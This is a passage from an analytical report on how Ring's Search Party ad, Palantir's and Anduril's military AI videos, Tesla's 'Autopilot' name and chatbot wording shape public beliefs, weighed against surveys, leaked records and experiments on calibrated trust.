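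The email is good evidence that the chief executive saw the dog finder as the start of something much larger, but weaker evidence of a plan to search for people. Taken literally, "first for finding dogs" implies only that another use would follow, which could be the wildfire alerts, though wildfires have little to do with crime. Siminoff was more specific with Pogue, describing how a similar feature might find people with dementia who had wandered off, so he had at least thought about extending it to people. But he said Ring was "not at all actively working on it" and would first have to think about unintended consequences.

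### How strong the reaction was

The best survey evidence is favorable to Ring. HarrisX (2026) showed Super Bowl ads to a nationally representative sample of 9,707 American adults, each of whom rated up to five ads chosen at random. Ring's came second of 70, with 91.8 points out of 100, on a scale that included believability and the effect on the advertiser's reputation. EMARKETER's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition* reported that it was the most liked ad of the night in a viewer survey by the measurement company iSpot. System1's *America's Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*, a ranking based on viewers' emotional responses, put it sixth with 4.5 stars, while ads with an AI message averaged 2.1. Its lowest placing was a tie for tenth in USA Today's ratings, which More About Advertising listed.

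These tests are strong evidence that most people enjoyed the ad when they saw it by itself. None of the published results covers privacy. HarrisX gives no dates for its interviews, so many respondents may have answered before they heard any criticism.

The evidence of anger comes mostly from social media. PeakMetrics collected 82,688 posts on Twitter and sorted them by tone:

| Subject of the posts | Positive | Negative |
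|---|---|---|
| The Super Bowl ad | 35.2% | 24.4% |
| Flock Safety | 4.4% | 61.4% |
| Everything about Ring | 14.1% | 48.9% |

Even here the ad did fairly well, and the partnership drew most of the hostility. But people who post about Ring are not a representative sample of the public, and PeakMetrics has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring services. Its estimate of Ring's "potential reach" that week, 154.7 billion, is nearly 20 times the world's population. The Minnesota law journal's post reports almost the same shares of positive and negative conversation, probably from the same data, so it should not count as independent evidence.

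The evidence of cancellations is even weaker. PeakMetrics found boycott or cancellation language in 17.1 percent of posts, but that doesn't show how many people cancelled. TechRadar mentions "a number of customers" returning cameras, and Pogue mentions videos of people smashing theirs, but neither gives a count. The damage to Ring's sales could have been serious or negligible.

Senator Markey posted that the ad was "definitely not about dogs" but about mass surveillance. He had been investigating Ring for years, so his post shows that the ad gave an existing critic an opportunity to speak, not that it changed a legislator's mind. The law journal's post claims a wider effect, a "bipartisan privacy reckoning" in Minnesota. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that cities were ending their contracts with Flock, and that the ad had made "millions" wary of Flock even though it showed only Ring's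 technology. Ending a contract takes more commitment than writing a post, so it is stronger evidence of concern. However, the cancellations can't be attributed to the ad alone, because reports that police had used Flock's system on behalf of ICE were already circulating. The claim about "millions" is also hard to check against ad tests and tweets.

### Did the ad hide the surveillance or reveal it?

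Privacy expert Chris Gilliard told 404 Media that the ad was a clumsy attempt to "put a cuddly face" on networked surveillance. The leaked email supports this reading, since Siminoff talked to employees about crime and to the public about dogs. The ad tests also support it, because if most viewers saw a warm story about a neighborhood, the ad succeeded in making the surveillance look friendly.

The ad openly showed the capability that alarmed people. Siminoff said that one post sets the cameras searching, and the blue rings showed the scale of the search. Critics could object on the basis of the broadcast alone. The ad left out the default setting, which would have made Ring look worse, and the camera owner's right to ignore an alert, which would have made Ring look better.

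Siminoff regrets the second omission. He told Pogue that he would have replaced the blue rings with an explanation that owners get an alert and choose whether to respond. Tuohy reports in *After search party backlash ring is still avoiding the bigger questions* that Siminoff also told the New York Times that the image had perhaps "triggered" people and that future ads would contain fewer maps. Tuohy replied that graphics were not the problem. A version without the rings would describe the sharing of clips more accurately, but it would also make it harder to see that a whole neighborhood's cameras were searching at once, which was what had troubled viewers.

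The opposite reading is that the ad informed the public by accident. *The “Search Party” Backfire* calls it a "rare moment of corporate transparency", and the muted response to the feature's launch supports that view. Siminoff said Ring had been "banging pots" about Search Party in the fall, emailing tens of millions of customers, and had heard nothing back. That somewhat overstates the silence, since GeekWire recalled that the default setting had raised privacy concerns at the time, but the reaction was far smaller than the one to the ad. Ring's emails went only to its customers, while nearly 138 million people watched the Super Bowl, including many who don't own a Ring camera but walk past one every day.

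Texas Standard's *Ring ends security partnership amid ad backlash* adds that many people learned through the ad of Ring's deals with Flock and with Axon, which makes Tasers and helps run Community Requests. Neither company appears in the ad. Reporters and campaigners used the attention Ring had paid for to explain the deals, which had been public for months.

It is less clear that people came away with accurate beliefs. Pogue quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Ring shares data with Flock, although the integration never launched. Others confused Search Party with Community Requests. Siminoff said that people who don't necessarily know how the feature works were overreacting. He had a point, though police can get footage without the owner's agreement if they have a warrant or a life is in immediate danger. A useful survey would have asked people whether Search Party is on by default, who sees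 a match first and whether the police receive it. There is good reason to think that awareness of Ring's camera network rose, but without such a survey there is little evidence on whether trust in it became better calibrated.

The attention also did not clearly hurt Ring much beyond the loss of the Flock deal. Search Party is still running and now also covers the United Kingdom. In August, Ring announced stronger default encryption, which *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* (Bonk, 2026) described as a response to privacy worries. Under the new system, Ring keeps the key to a customer's video for only 24 hours. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to turn their cameras off, nonetheless calls this "a big security improvement" and a victory for Ring's longtime critics. The ad may have hastened the change, but Ring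 had been under pressure long before it aired.

### Who made the ad

System1 credits the ad to Ring's in-house team and two outside firms, Miniac and Bemo. The credit doesn't show who proposed the blue rings, who left out the default setting, or whether an engineer or privacy specialist read the script, so marketing staff's involvement in those choices is only an inference. The October email is evidence only about executives and doesn't show what the ad's makers intended.

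Siminoff's role is better established. He narrated the ad, lent it his own dog and later said he would have changed the blue rings. Amazon calls him Ring's "chief inventor", so a lack of knowledge about how the feature worked probably doesn't explain what the script left out.

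## Palantir's and Anduril's demonstration videos for military AI

TITAN and Lattice are AI systems that help soldiers find and attack targets. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces can try them to find out how they work, as Ring camera owners can with Search Party. Palantir, a data analysis company, builds TITAN for the US Army under a contract worth about $178 million. Lattice is the main software of Anduril, a company Palmer Luckey founded in 2017 that makes drones and other weapons. Both companies have presented these products in videos that mix real footage with computer animation. Almost everything in the videos goes well, but military records that reporters obtained in the fall of 2025 describe several failures of Anduril's products.

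### What a decision-support system does

A military decision-support system gathers and analyzes information, then suggests what to do. Suppose a drone films a vehicle in a wood while a radio receiver picks up signals from the same spot. The software connects the two reports, classifies the vehicle as a rocket launcher and marks it on a map. It then lists the weapons within range and estimates the damage each would do to nearby buildings. An officer picks a weapon or rejects the target. If there is an attack, the software compares pictures from before and after to judge whether the attack worked. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists all these tasks among the uses of AI in Maven, a Palantir system that US forces reportedly used in the war with Iran.

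The officer's decision separates such a system from a fully autonomous weapon, but it is only as good as the information behind it. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. RUSI calls this a human error, although AI tools were almost certainly involved at some stage. Combining sources can help prevent such mistakes when the sources are independent, as when a camera and a radio receiver both detect a launcher, but not when two databases have copied the same outdated entry.

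### What the videos show

*Demonstrating the Future of War* summarizes Vanderborght and Nadibaidze's 2025 study of the TITAN and Lattice videos. The two political scientists collected the videos from the companies' websites and social media channels. They also watched the companies' videos for other products to look for common themes, and read interviews and opinion pieces for context. For each video, they asked what it demonstrated and how, who appeared in it, whether it mentioned an enemy, and how it portrayed people, software, hardware, the surroundings and war. They did not count how often anything appeared.

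In the TITAN video, a dark truck stands against a black background while Claire Reimer, a Palantir engineer, explains what it does. When Reimer says that soldiers will have the latest AI models "wherever the mission takes them", the picture changes to desert, forest, tundra and a ruined town, all without people. About halfway through, viewers see the screen a soldier would use, with maps, satellite images and menus. Reimer promises "higher confidence targets for users to review" but does not mention that some of those targets might be wrong.

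Anduril's 2023 Lattice video lasts eight minutes and has three presenters. Over shots of empty seas and skies, Christian Brose, the chief strategy officer, warns that America's rivals are building weapons that can destroy its forces. Brose's answer is huge numbers of cheap drones. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, says Lattice is already "automating the operations of hundreds of robotic systems" around the world. Kevin Chlan, a former Navy fighter pilot who now works in business development at Anduril, describes groups of drones that fight "under human supervision". As he speaks, animated aircraft chase a red dot through uninhabited mountains, and the only supervision shown is an officer at a laptop.

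Neither video shows a civilian, a casualty, a malfunction or a mistaken target. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze add that such videos leave out the destruction of civilian objects. This is slightly too broad, since the TITAN video shows a town with wrecked buildings and roads. The videos' main faults are framing and omission. Someone with access to Anduril's records could check Schimpf's capability claim of "hundreds of robotic systems", but the videos convey most of their message through scenery.

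The companies have not said who wrote or edited the videos, so the involvement of marketing staff is only an inference. The presenters, however, are known. Reimer is an engineer, Schimpf and Brose help run Anduril, and Chlan has flown in the kind of aircraft that the drones are supposed to accompany. If the videos mislead, the cause is therefore unlikely to be a lack of technical knowledge, and it may not be publicists distorting what engineers tell them.

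### Claiming to know the next war

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that the companies use these videos to claim "epistemic authority", the standing of a source that deserves to be believed. Unlike a tank, software that combines data has little to show except a screen, so the company creates an imaginary battlefield where it decides what the enemy does, how clear the data are and how the fight ends. An engineer or a former pilot explains the action, which makes it look more like expert knowledge and less like advertising. A viewer who accepts the scene also accepts its forecast that the side with more drones and faster software will win. Buying the software then seems necessary for survival, and also a moral duty because the enemy is an authoritarian state.

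Luckey made the same case in a TED talk in April 2025, using two vivid scenarios he had made up. In the first, China attacks Taiwan and the United States fails to stop it because it has too few weapons. In the second, Lattice coordinates fleets of AI-driven weapons and the invasion fails.

The researchers also find a contradiction in the Lattice video between Brose's talk of deterring a war and pictures that show how to win one. This criticism is weaker, because deterrence often depends on convincing an enemy that it would lose. Luckey told the TED audience that America would regain deterrence by proving it had "the capacity to win."

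The researchers worry that the videos could make leaders readier to use force and numb the public to its consequences, but they did not interview or survey viewers, and a close reading of the videos can't show what viewers came to believe. An experiment could show one group the TITAN video and another group a version in which the software mistakes a school bus for a launcher, then ask both groups how often they think the system makes mistakes. The study also doesn't compare the videos with advertisements for other weapons. Makers of ordinary missiles seldom show the dead in their advertisements either, so the empty landscapes may be typical of arms marketing and have little to do with AI.

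### "Nominate targets" and other euphemisms

At a trade show in 2024, a Palantir employee told visitors that the company's Gaia map tool lets users "nominate targets of interest". Journalist Caroline Haskins, who was there, explained that the tool helps people choose which places to bomb. The employee's phrase makes an attack sound like an office procedure and omits the bomb, the people who drop it and the people it hits.

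Military officers, however, use "target nomination" as an ordinary technical term. It means formally proposing a target, which someone with more authority then approves or rejects. It is more exact than "choose what to bomb", because the user of the tool doesn't make the final choice. The term can therefore inform a military buyer but mislead members of the public who don't know its technical meaning.

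| Phrase | Who used it | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Nominate targets of interest" | Palantir employee at the trade show | Propose people or places to attack |
| "Delivery of effects" | Schimpf, in the Lattice video | Strikes, and other actions such as jamming |
| "Attritable" | Brose, in the Lattice video | Cheap enough to lose in combat |
| "Developmental learnings" | Anduril, on a video of its Omen drone crashing | What the company learned from the crash |

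Some of the sales language is blunt. Anduril has advertised Lattice as a way to speed up "the closing of complex kill chains", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. A company trying to hide its product's purpose would be unlikely to use this phrase. Much of the soft language may be military jargon that marketing staff picked up from their customers. That would make it less deceitful but no easier for outsiders to understand. An editor could easily fix it by writing, for example, "Gaia helps analysts propose places to attack, and a commander decides."

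### Lattice at sea and in the Army

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice. The boats rejected their instructions, sat idle and became a hazard to other vessels. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The Wall Street Journal first reported the failure that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of its article. Four sailors had written in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives gave the military misleading guidance. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

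This incident is directly relevant to the Lattice video, in which groups of drones always follow commands. However, it was only one exercise, and Anduril says it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

The Army's experience concerns security. Anduril led a $100 million project, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners, to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer for the project, wrote an internal memo that rated the prototype "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports the main reasons:

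- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not trace misuse.
- Other companies' applications were running on it without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 each that still needed assessment.

On September 30, Anduril published an article about a live-fire exercise with NGC2 in Colorado. It contrasted a team "struggling with delays" on the old equipment with another "firing digitally in seconds". The article and the account of NGC2's security problems could both be accurate, because a system can be fast but insecure. Whether Anduril left out something it should have disclosed depends on how much it had fixed by then and whether the article's writer knew about the problems.

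After the memo leaked in October, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Reporter Mark Pomerleau, who had obtained the memo, wrote that the Army said it had already mitigated several of the risks. The Army's later decisions suggest that it was sincere. In March 2026 it gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose the company to lead work on NGC2's shared data layer, together with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), written after a visit to a training exercise, reports that by August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Lattice. The Army knows far more about the system than any journalist, so its continued purchases are evidence in Anduril's favor. But they don't prove the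 early criticism wrong, since the Army may have bought the system because the developers fixed it.

### Crashing drones and Anduril's defense

The best-known failures involve Anduril's aircraft, so they are better evidence of the company's general reliability than of the Lattice video's accuracy. Altius is a winged drone that can scout or carry explosives. Anduril has described it as battle-ready, and in March 2025 Luckey said that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Eight months later, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that one Altius had plunged 8,000 feet into the ground during an Air Force test in Florida and that another had spiraled down in a separate test.

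Reuters also looked into Ghost, a small helicopter drone. Anduril sent about 40 of them to Ukraine early in the war, where the first version performed poorly under Russian jamming, according to four people familiar with the matter. A newer model, Ghost X, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025.

Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior called these "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and said that test failures were a natural and intentional part of the company's work. Anduril expanded on this in a blog post, admitting "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. In one Altius trial, they found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and the drone flew successfully two days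 after the fix. The fix was creditable engineering, but a recoiling launch tube is a different problem from a drone crashing.

The company is right that a list of crashes doesn't show how reliable a drone is without the number of flights. Two crashes would be unremarkable in 400 flights of an experimental model but alarming in ten flights of the model on sale. Anduril could settle the matter by publishing results for each version. Prior instead told Reuters that Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" and gave no results, and Reuters could not work out the failure rate. The blog post claims that an Army brigade with Ghost X "performed 300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in training than units without it. Read literally, this means four times as effectively, but the number is of little use because the post doesn't define effectiveness or give any assurance that the units were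 otherwise alike.

The argument about testing also doesn't cover the problems in Ukraine, where soldiers were using the drones in combat. Prior pointed out that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and the blog post acknowledges that both Altius and Ghost struggled with it early in the war. Anduril says it has since redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian feedback. Britain, which arranged a later delivery of Altius drones, says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with them. The sailors' complaint is harder to resolve by fixing the drones, because it was partly about what Anduril's representatives had told the Navy.

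In an interview for *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), Schimpf gave another explanation, that older defense contractors were "fighting dirty" to protect their business. Those contractors certainly have a motive, but the Air Force wrote the summary of the Altius crashes and the Army wrote the memo on NGC2, so a rival could at most have helped to spread these documents.

Anduril has since had successes to report. *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes an Army exercise in which a helicopter crew used a larger Altius to find a target, share the data and strike.

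### Taiwan's 100 percent hit rate

The most impressive figure for Altius comes from one of its customers. In June 2026 Taiwan's army fired the Altius-600M at targets at sea for the first time, and ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026) reported that the military's news agency had announced a 100 percent hit rate. The announcement did not give the number of shots. Lariosa's *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (2026) mentions at least three launchers with four drones each. If the army fired 12 drones and all of them hit, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a drone that hits 78 percent of the time would hit 12 in a row in about one in 20 such exercises (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). With only four shots, a drone that hits 47 percent of the time would have the same chance of a perfect result.

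The army held other drone drills the same day. More than 90 percent of all the firings went smoothly, but some munitions missed or failed to explode, according to *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊 呂坤修上將：從實彈訓練中找出問題* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times. The article does not identify the drones that failed. If none was an Altius, the 100 percent figure stands. The army's plans for the second half of the year included attacks at night and beyond visual range, which are harder and closer to wartime conditions.

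In September the army included the Altius-600M in a joint live-fire exercise for the first time, and one hit a target ship, according to 莊 (2026), in *賴清德視導九鵬三軍聯合實彈射擊 首納攻擊無人機驗證*. The OECD's database of AI incidents repeats the 100 percent rate from the June drill in an AI-generated entry, *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions*. The entry describes the drones' accuracy as "perfect" and, like the army's announcement, gives no number of shots. The database therefore presents a military press office's claim as a finding, and Anduril's marketing staff were not needed to pass it on.

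A perfect hit rate would also not show that the drones are ready for use. Taiwan received its first batch without chargers, because the manufacturer's chargers were made in China and the United States had left them out of the offer. As of September, American staff still had to recharge the drones, according to another Liberty Times (自由時報) article, *數百架ALTIUS無人機來台有電池卻沒充電器形同癱瘓 國軍急亡羊補牢* (2026). The army replied that the drones had arrived fully charged, that their readiness was unaffected and that new chargers were on the way.

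### Who watches, and who can check

Military buyers have the least need to believe a promotional video because they can test the product themselves. The Air Force's test summary and the Army's memo show that US forces test products they are offered and report frankly on the results. A video may still influence which products they test.

Legislators, who approve the money but don't run the tests, have heard the same case as viewers of the Lattice video, from two of the same people. Brian Schimpf addressed a House subcommittee on defense innovation (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023), and Christian Brose told another House committee that America's defense industry had "failed to keep pace" (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024). Unlike the video's viewers, legislators can ask questions at a hearing, and they have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for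 Congress. ExecutiveGov reports that the office found gaps in the Army's schedule and cost data for NGC2 and that the Pentagon accepted its recommendations. These findings are useful to a budget committee but don't establish how often the software is wrong.

Investors have a large stake in Anduril's reputation. In June 2025 they offered eight times as much as the company sought in a $2.5 billion funding round, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, and Schimpf is considering a public share offering. Misleading investors can also bring legal liability. Palantir's shares fell more than 7 percent on the day the NGC2 memo became news, so at least some of its investors learned of the product's problems from the press. Recruits are probably part of the audience too, since both companies promote themselves on LinkedIn, but there is no good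 evidence of what recruits or the general public took from the videos.

Secrecy gives outsiders a distorted sample of test results. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the performance of Anduril's equipment, citing laws on state secrets. The US Air Force confirmed that the Altius test had taken place but said nothing more. Taiwan's army would not comment on how its drones performed, but announced a perfect score seven months later. Companies and their customers publish successes, while most failures become public through leaks. ShotSpotter's critics could obtain Chicago's dispatch records and count the results. Nobody outside the military has comparable records for Lattice, TITAN or Altius, so the public can't tell whether the videos or the leaks better reflect how the products usually perform.

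## Experiments on product names, disclaimers and human-like wording

Nobody has asked viewers of the TITAN and Lattice videos what they came to believe, and the published tests of Ring's ad mostly measured how much people liked it. Experiments on driver assistance in cars and on chatbots have tested the effects of wording more directly, by giving different people different wording and comparing what they then believe or do. A name or a short video can change what people think a product is, but there is much less evidence that it changes how they use the product.

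### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

Autopilot was Tesla's name for a feature that steered the car and controlled its speed while the driver supervised, which engineers call Level 2 automation. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers by telephone. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random from five used for Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe the systems, so the drivers had to rely mostly on the names.

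Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for any other name. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other names. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports that Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behavior in the survey and that the other four names differed much less from one another. About 800 drivers answered for each name, so the 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

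The answers also didn't match how the systems worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet fewer drivers thought it was safe to let go with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, which Tesla's manual called a "hands-on feature".

Many of the surveyed drivers must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so their answers may reflect years of news coverage as well as the word itself. Few had driven a car with a Level 2 system, and Tesla objected that the results did not represent its owners. That is fair, but the name also matters to people who are deciding whether to buy the car or have just borrowed it. The survey also measured what drivers believed, not how they drove. IIHS mentions fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel,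 but a crash report can't show what the driver thought the name meant.

A second IIHS study tested an interface design. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz whose dashboard showed a green steering wheel when lane centering was keeping the car in its lane and a gray one when it wasn't. Half first got a short briefing on the icons. Most of those who weren't briefed had trouble telling when lane centering was off, even though the dashboard showed it. Many of the briefed volunteers could tell, though they often couldn't explain why it had stopped.

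### How Tesla lost the name in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023. The case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge described Tesla's naming as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

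The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV accepted the findings but, before any suspension, gave Tesla 60 days to drop the name "Autopilot" or confirm that its cars could drive without a human monitoring them (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). Tesla dropped the name and, according to Carscoops (2026), discontinued the feature altogether in the United States and Canada. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

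On February 13, 2026, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the decision. Tesla had said in December that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem. This is weak evidence, since a driver who overestimates a feature doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Tesla made a better argument in court, quoted in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026), that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous.

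The IIHS survey can't show whether such statements cancel out the name, because the drivers surveyed saw none. An experiment could give everyone Tesla's warnings and vary only the name. People can miss a sentence on a website much more easily than a product's name, and proof of what they saw also matters in court. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action over "Full Self-Driving" because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

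### How to measure calibrated trust

A survey that asks people whether they trust AI can't show whether their trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how often the AI is right. It also matters whether researchers measure an attitude, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) calls trust, or a choice, which it calls reliance. The two can differ, for example when someone who distrusts a chatbot uses its answer anyway because a deadline is near.

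Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two measures of how well people's confidence fits the facts. For the first, calibration error, they grouped answers by how confident people were in them. In each group, they compared the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

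Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of 60 answers and gets 42 (70 percent) right, and is 50 percent sure of 40 others and gets 20 (50 percent) right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The person in the example scores about 0.60, counting ties as half. Calibration and discrimination are different skills. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, a user who is 80 percent sure of every answer has no calibration error but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

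Measuring reliance requires a different kind of test. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer a question alone, then see a chatbot's advice and answer again. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer. They defined over-reliance as taking advice that didn't help, and under-reliance as rejecting advice that would have helped. They then divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. If a warning cuts these shares from 80 and 40 percent to 60 and 30 percent, the ratio is still 2, which means people have become warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

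Some researchers also record whether people check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used logs to see who opened a chatbot's links or searched the web independently. These logs are better evidence than participants saying they would check.

### Chatbots as machines, tools or companions

Companies advertise chatbots both as productivity tools and as company for the lonely. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether such portrayals affect what people believe. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the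 models learn. They differed in one part, which presented the models as machines with an inner mechanism, as tools for certain tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own.

Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group's average was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect persisted when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers drew conclusions that went beyond what they had heard. But the effect was modest, and the companion group's average rating for emotional capacities was still close to the bottom of the scale, at 2.15 compared with 1.62 in the other groups.

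The tool group trusted the models' output most, at 4.77 out of 7, and the companion group trusted it least, at 4.31. Seeing more of a mind in the chatbot therefore did not make people trust it more. A marketer who wants customers to rely on a chatbot's answers might do better to call it a tool than a friend. The result also complicates the common worry that human-like wording leads to too much trust, although such wording may do so in other ways.

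In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs, even though chatbots had become more familiar by then. This time participants also had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta in answering eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

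The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave Theta's answer, which ranged from 74 to 77 percent across the four groups. The one exception was that when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video followed it 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants. Thinking of the chatbot as a machine may have made them a little more alert to its mistakes.

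This null result is evidence against the idea that a few minutes of friendly marketing makes people accept wrong answers. But it is limited to trivia, where mistakes have no consequences. Chen and colleagues point out that people who use chatbots for medical advice or emotional support may react differently. The researchers also wrote the videos themselves and kept them similar, while a real campaign for a companion app would have music, actors and a much larger budget.

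Companies have a commercial reason to be careful with human-like wording. In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) reports that after a failure, people judge humanized AI more harshly and blame companies more if they overstated what their AI could do.

### Confident wording and longer answers

A chatbot's wording also influences how much people believe it. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 US participants. Each participant saw 40 answers, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself had assigned to the answer, which ordinary users never see.

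In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. Their discrimination scores were about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it. People were mostly too confident on the exam questions. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, and those who thought they knew the subject did no better.

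The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and in length. Their confidence closely matched the certainty of the wording. It also rose with length, from bare answers of about nine words, to short explanations of 24 to 34 words, to long ones of 64 to 115. Longer explanations did not help people spot mistakes. The average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

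Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved. People's final answers to the exam questions did not, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Accurate statements of uncertainty are therefore most useful to people who can check another source.

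The size of the overconfidence probably doesn't carry over to today's chatbots. The researchers deliberately chose a mix of easy and hard questions, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked overconfident. Newer models would also get many more of these questions right, which would make the same confidence less misplaced. The effect of length is more likely to last, because it concerns how people read and doesn't depend much on how good the model is.

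*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contradicted themselves.

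Citations can also mislead people, who tend to trust answers that contain references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). The results are probably mixed because sources help readers who open them, while other readers are reassured just by seeing them.

### Warnings attached to an answer

Bo and colleagues ran the most careful test of a warning. They asked 400 US participants to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants saw advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately wrong much of the time. One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a closing reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with color marking the words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw advice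 that implied the answer without stating it.

The plain reminder was the only change that significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it did so only on the logic questions, not on the jars. The benefit was too small to show up in the scores. Accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36 to 46 percent with the chatbot's help, with no significant difference between the groups. People who always chose correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's would have reached 62 percent. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated false alarms.

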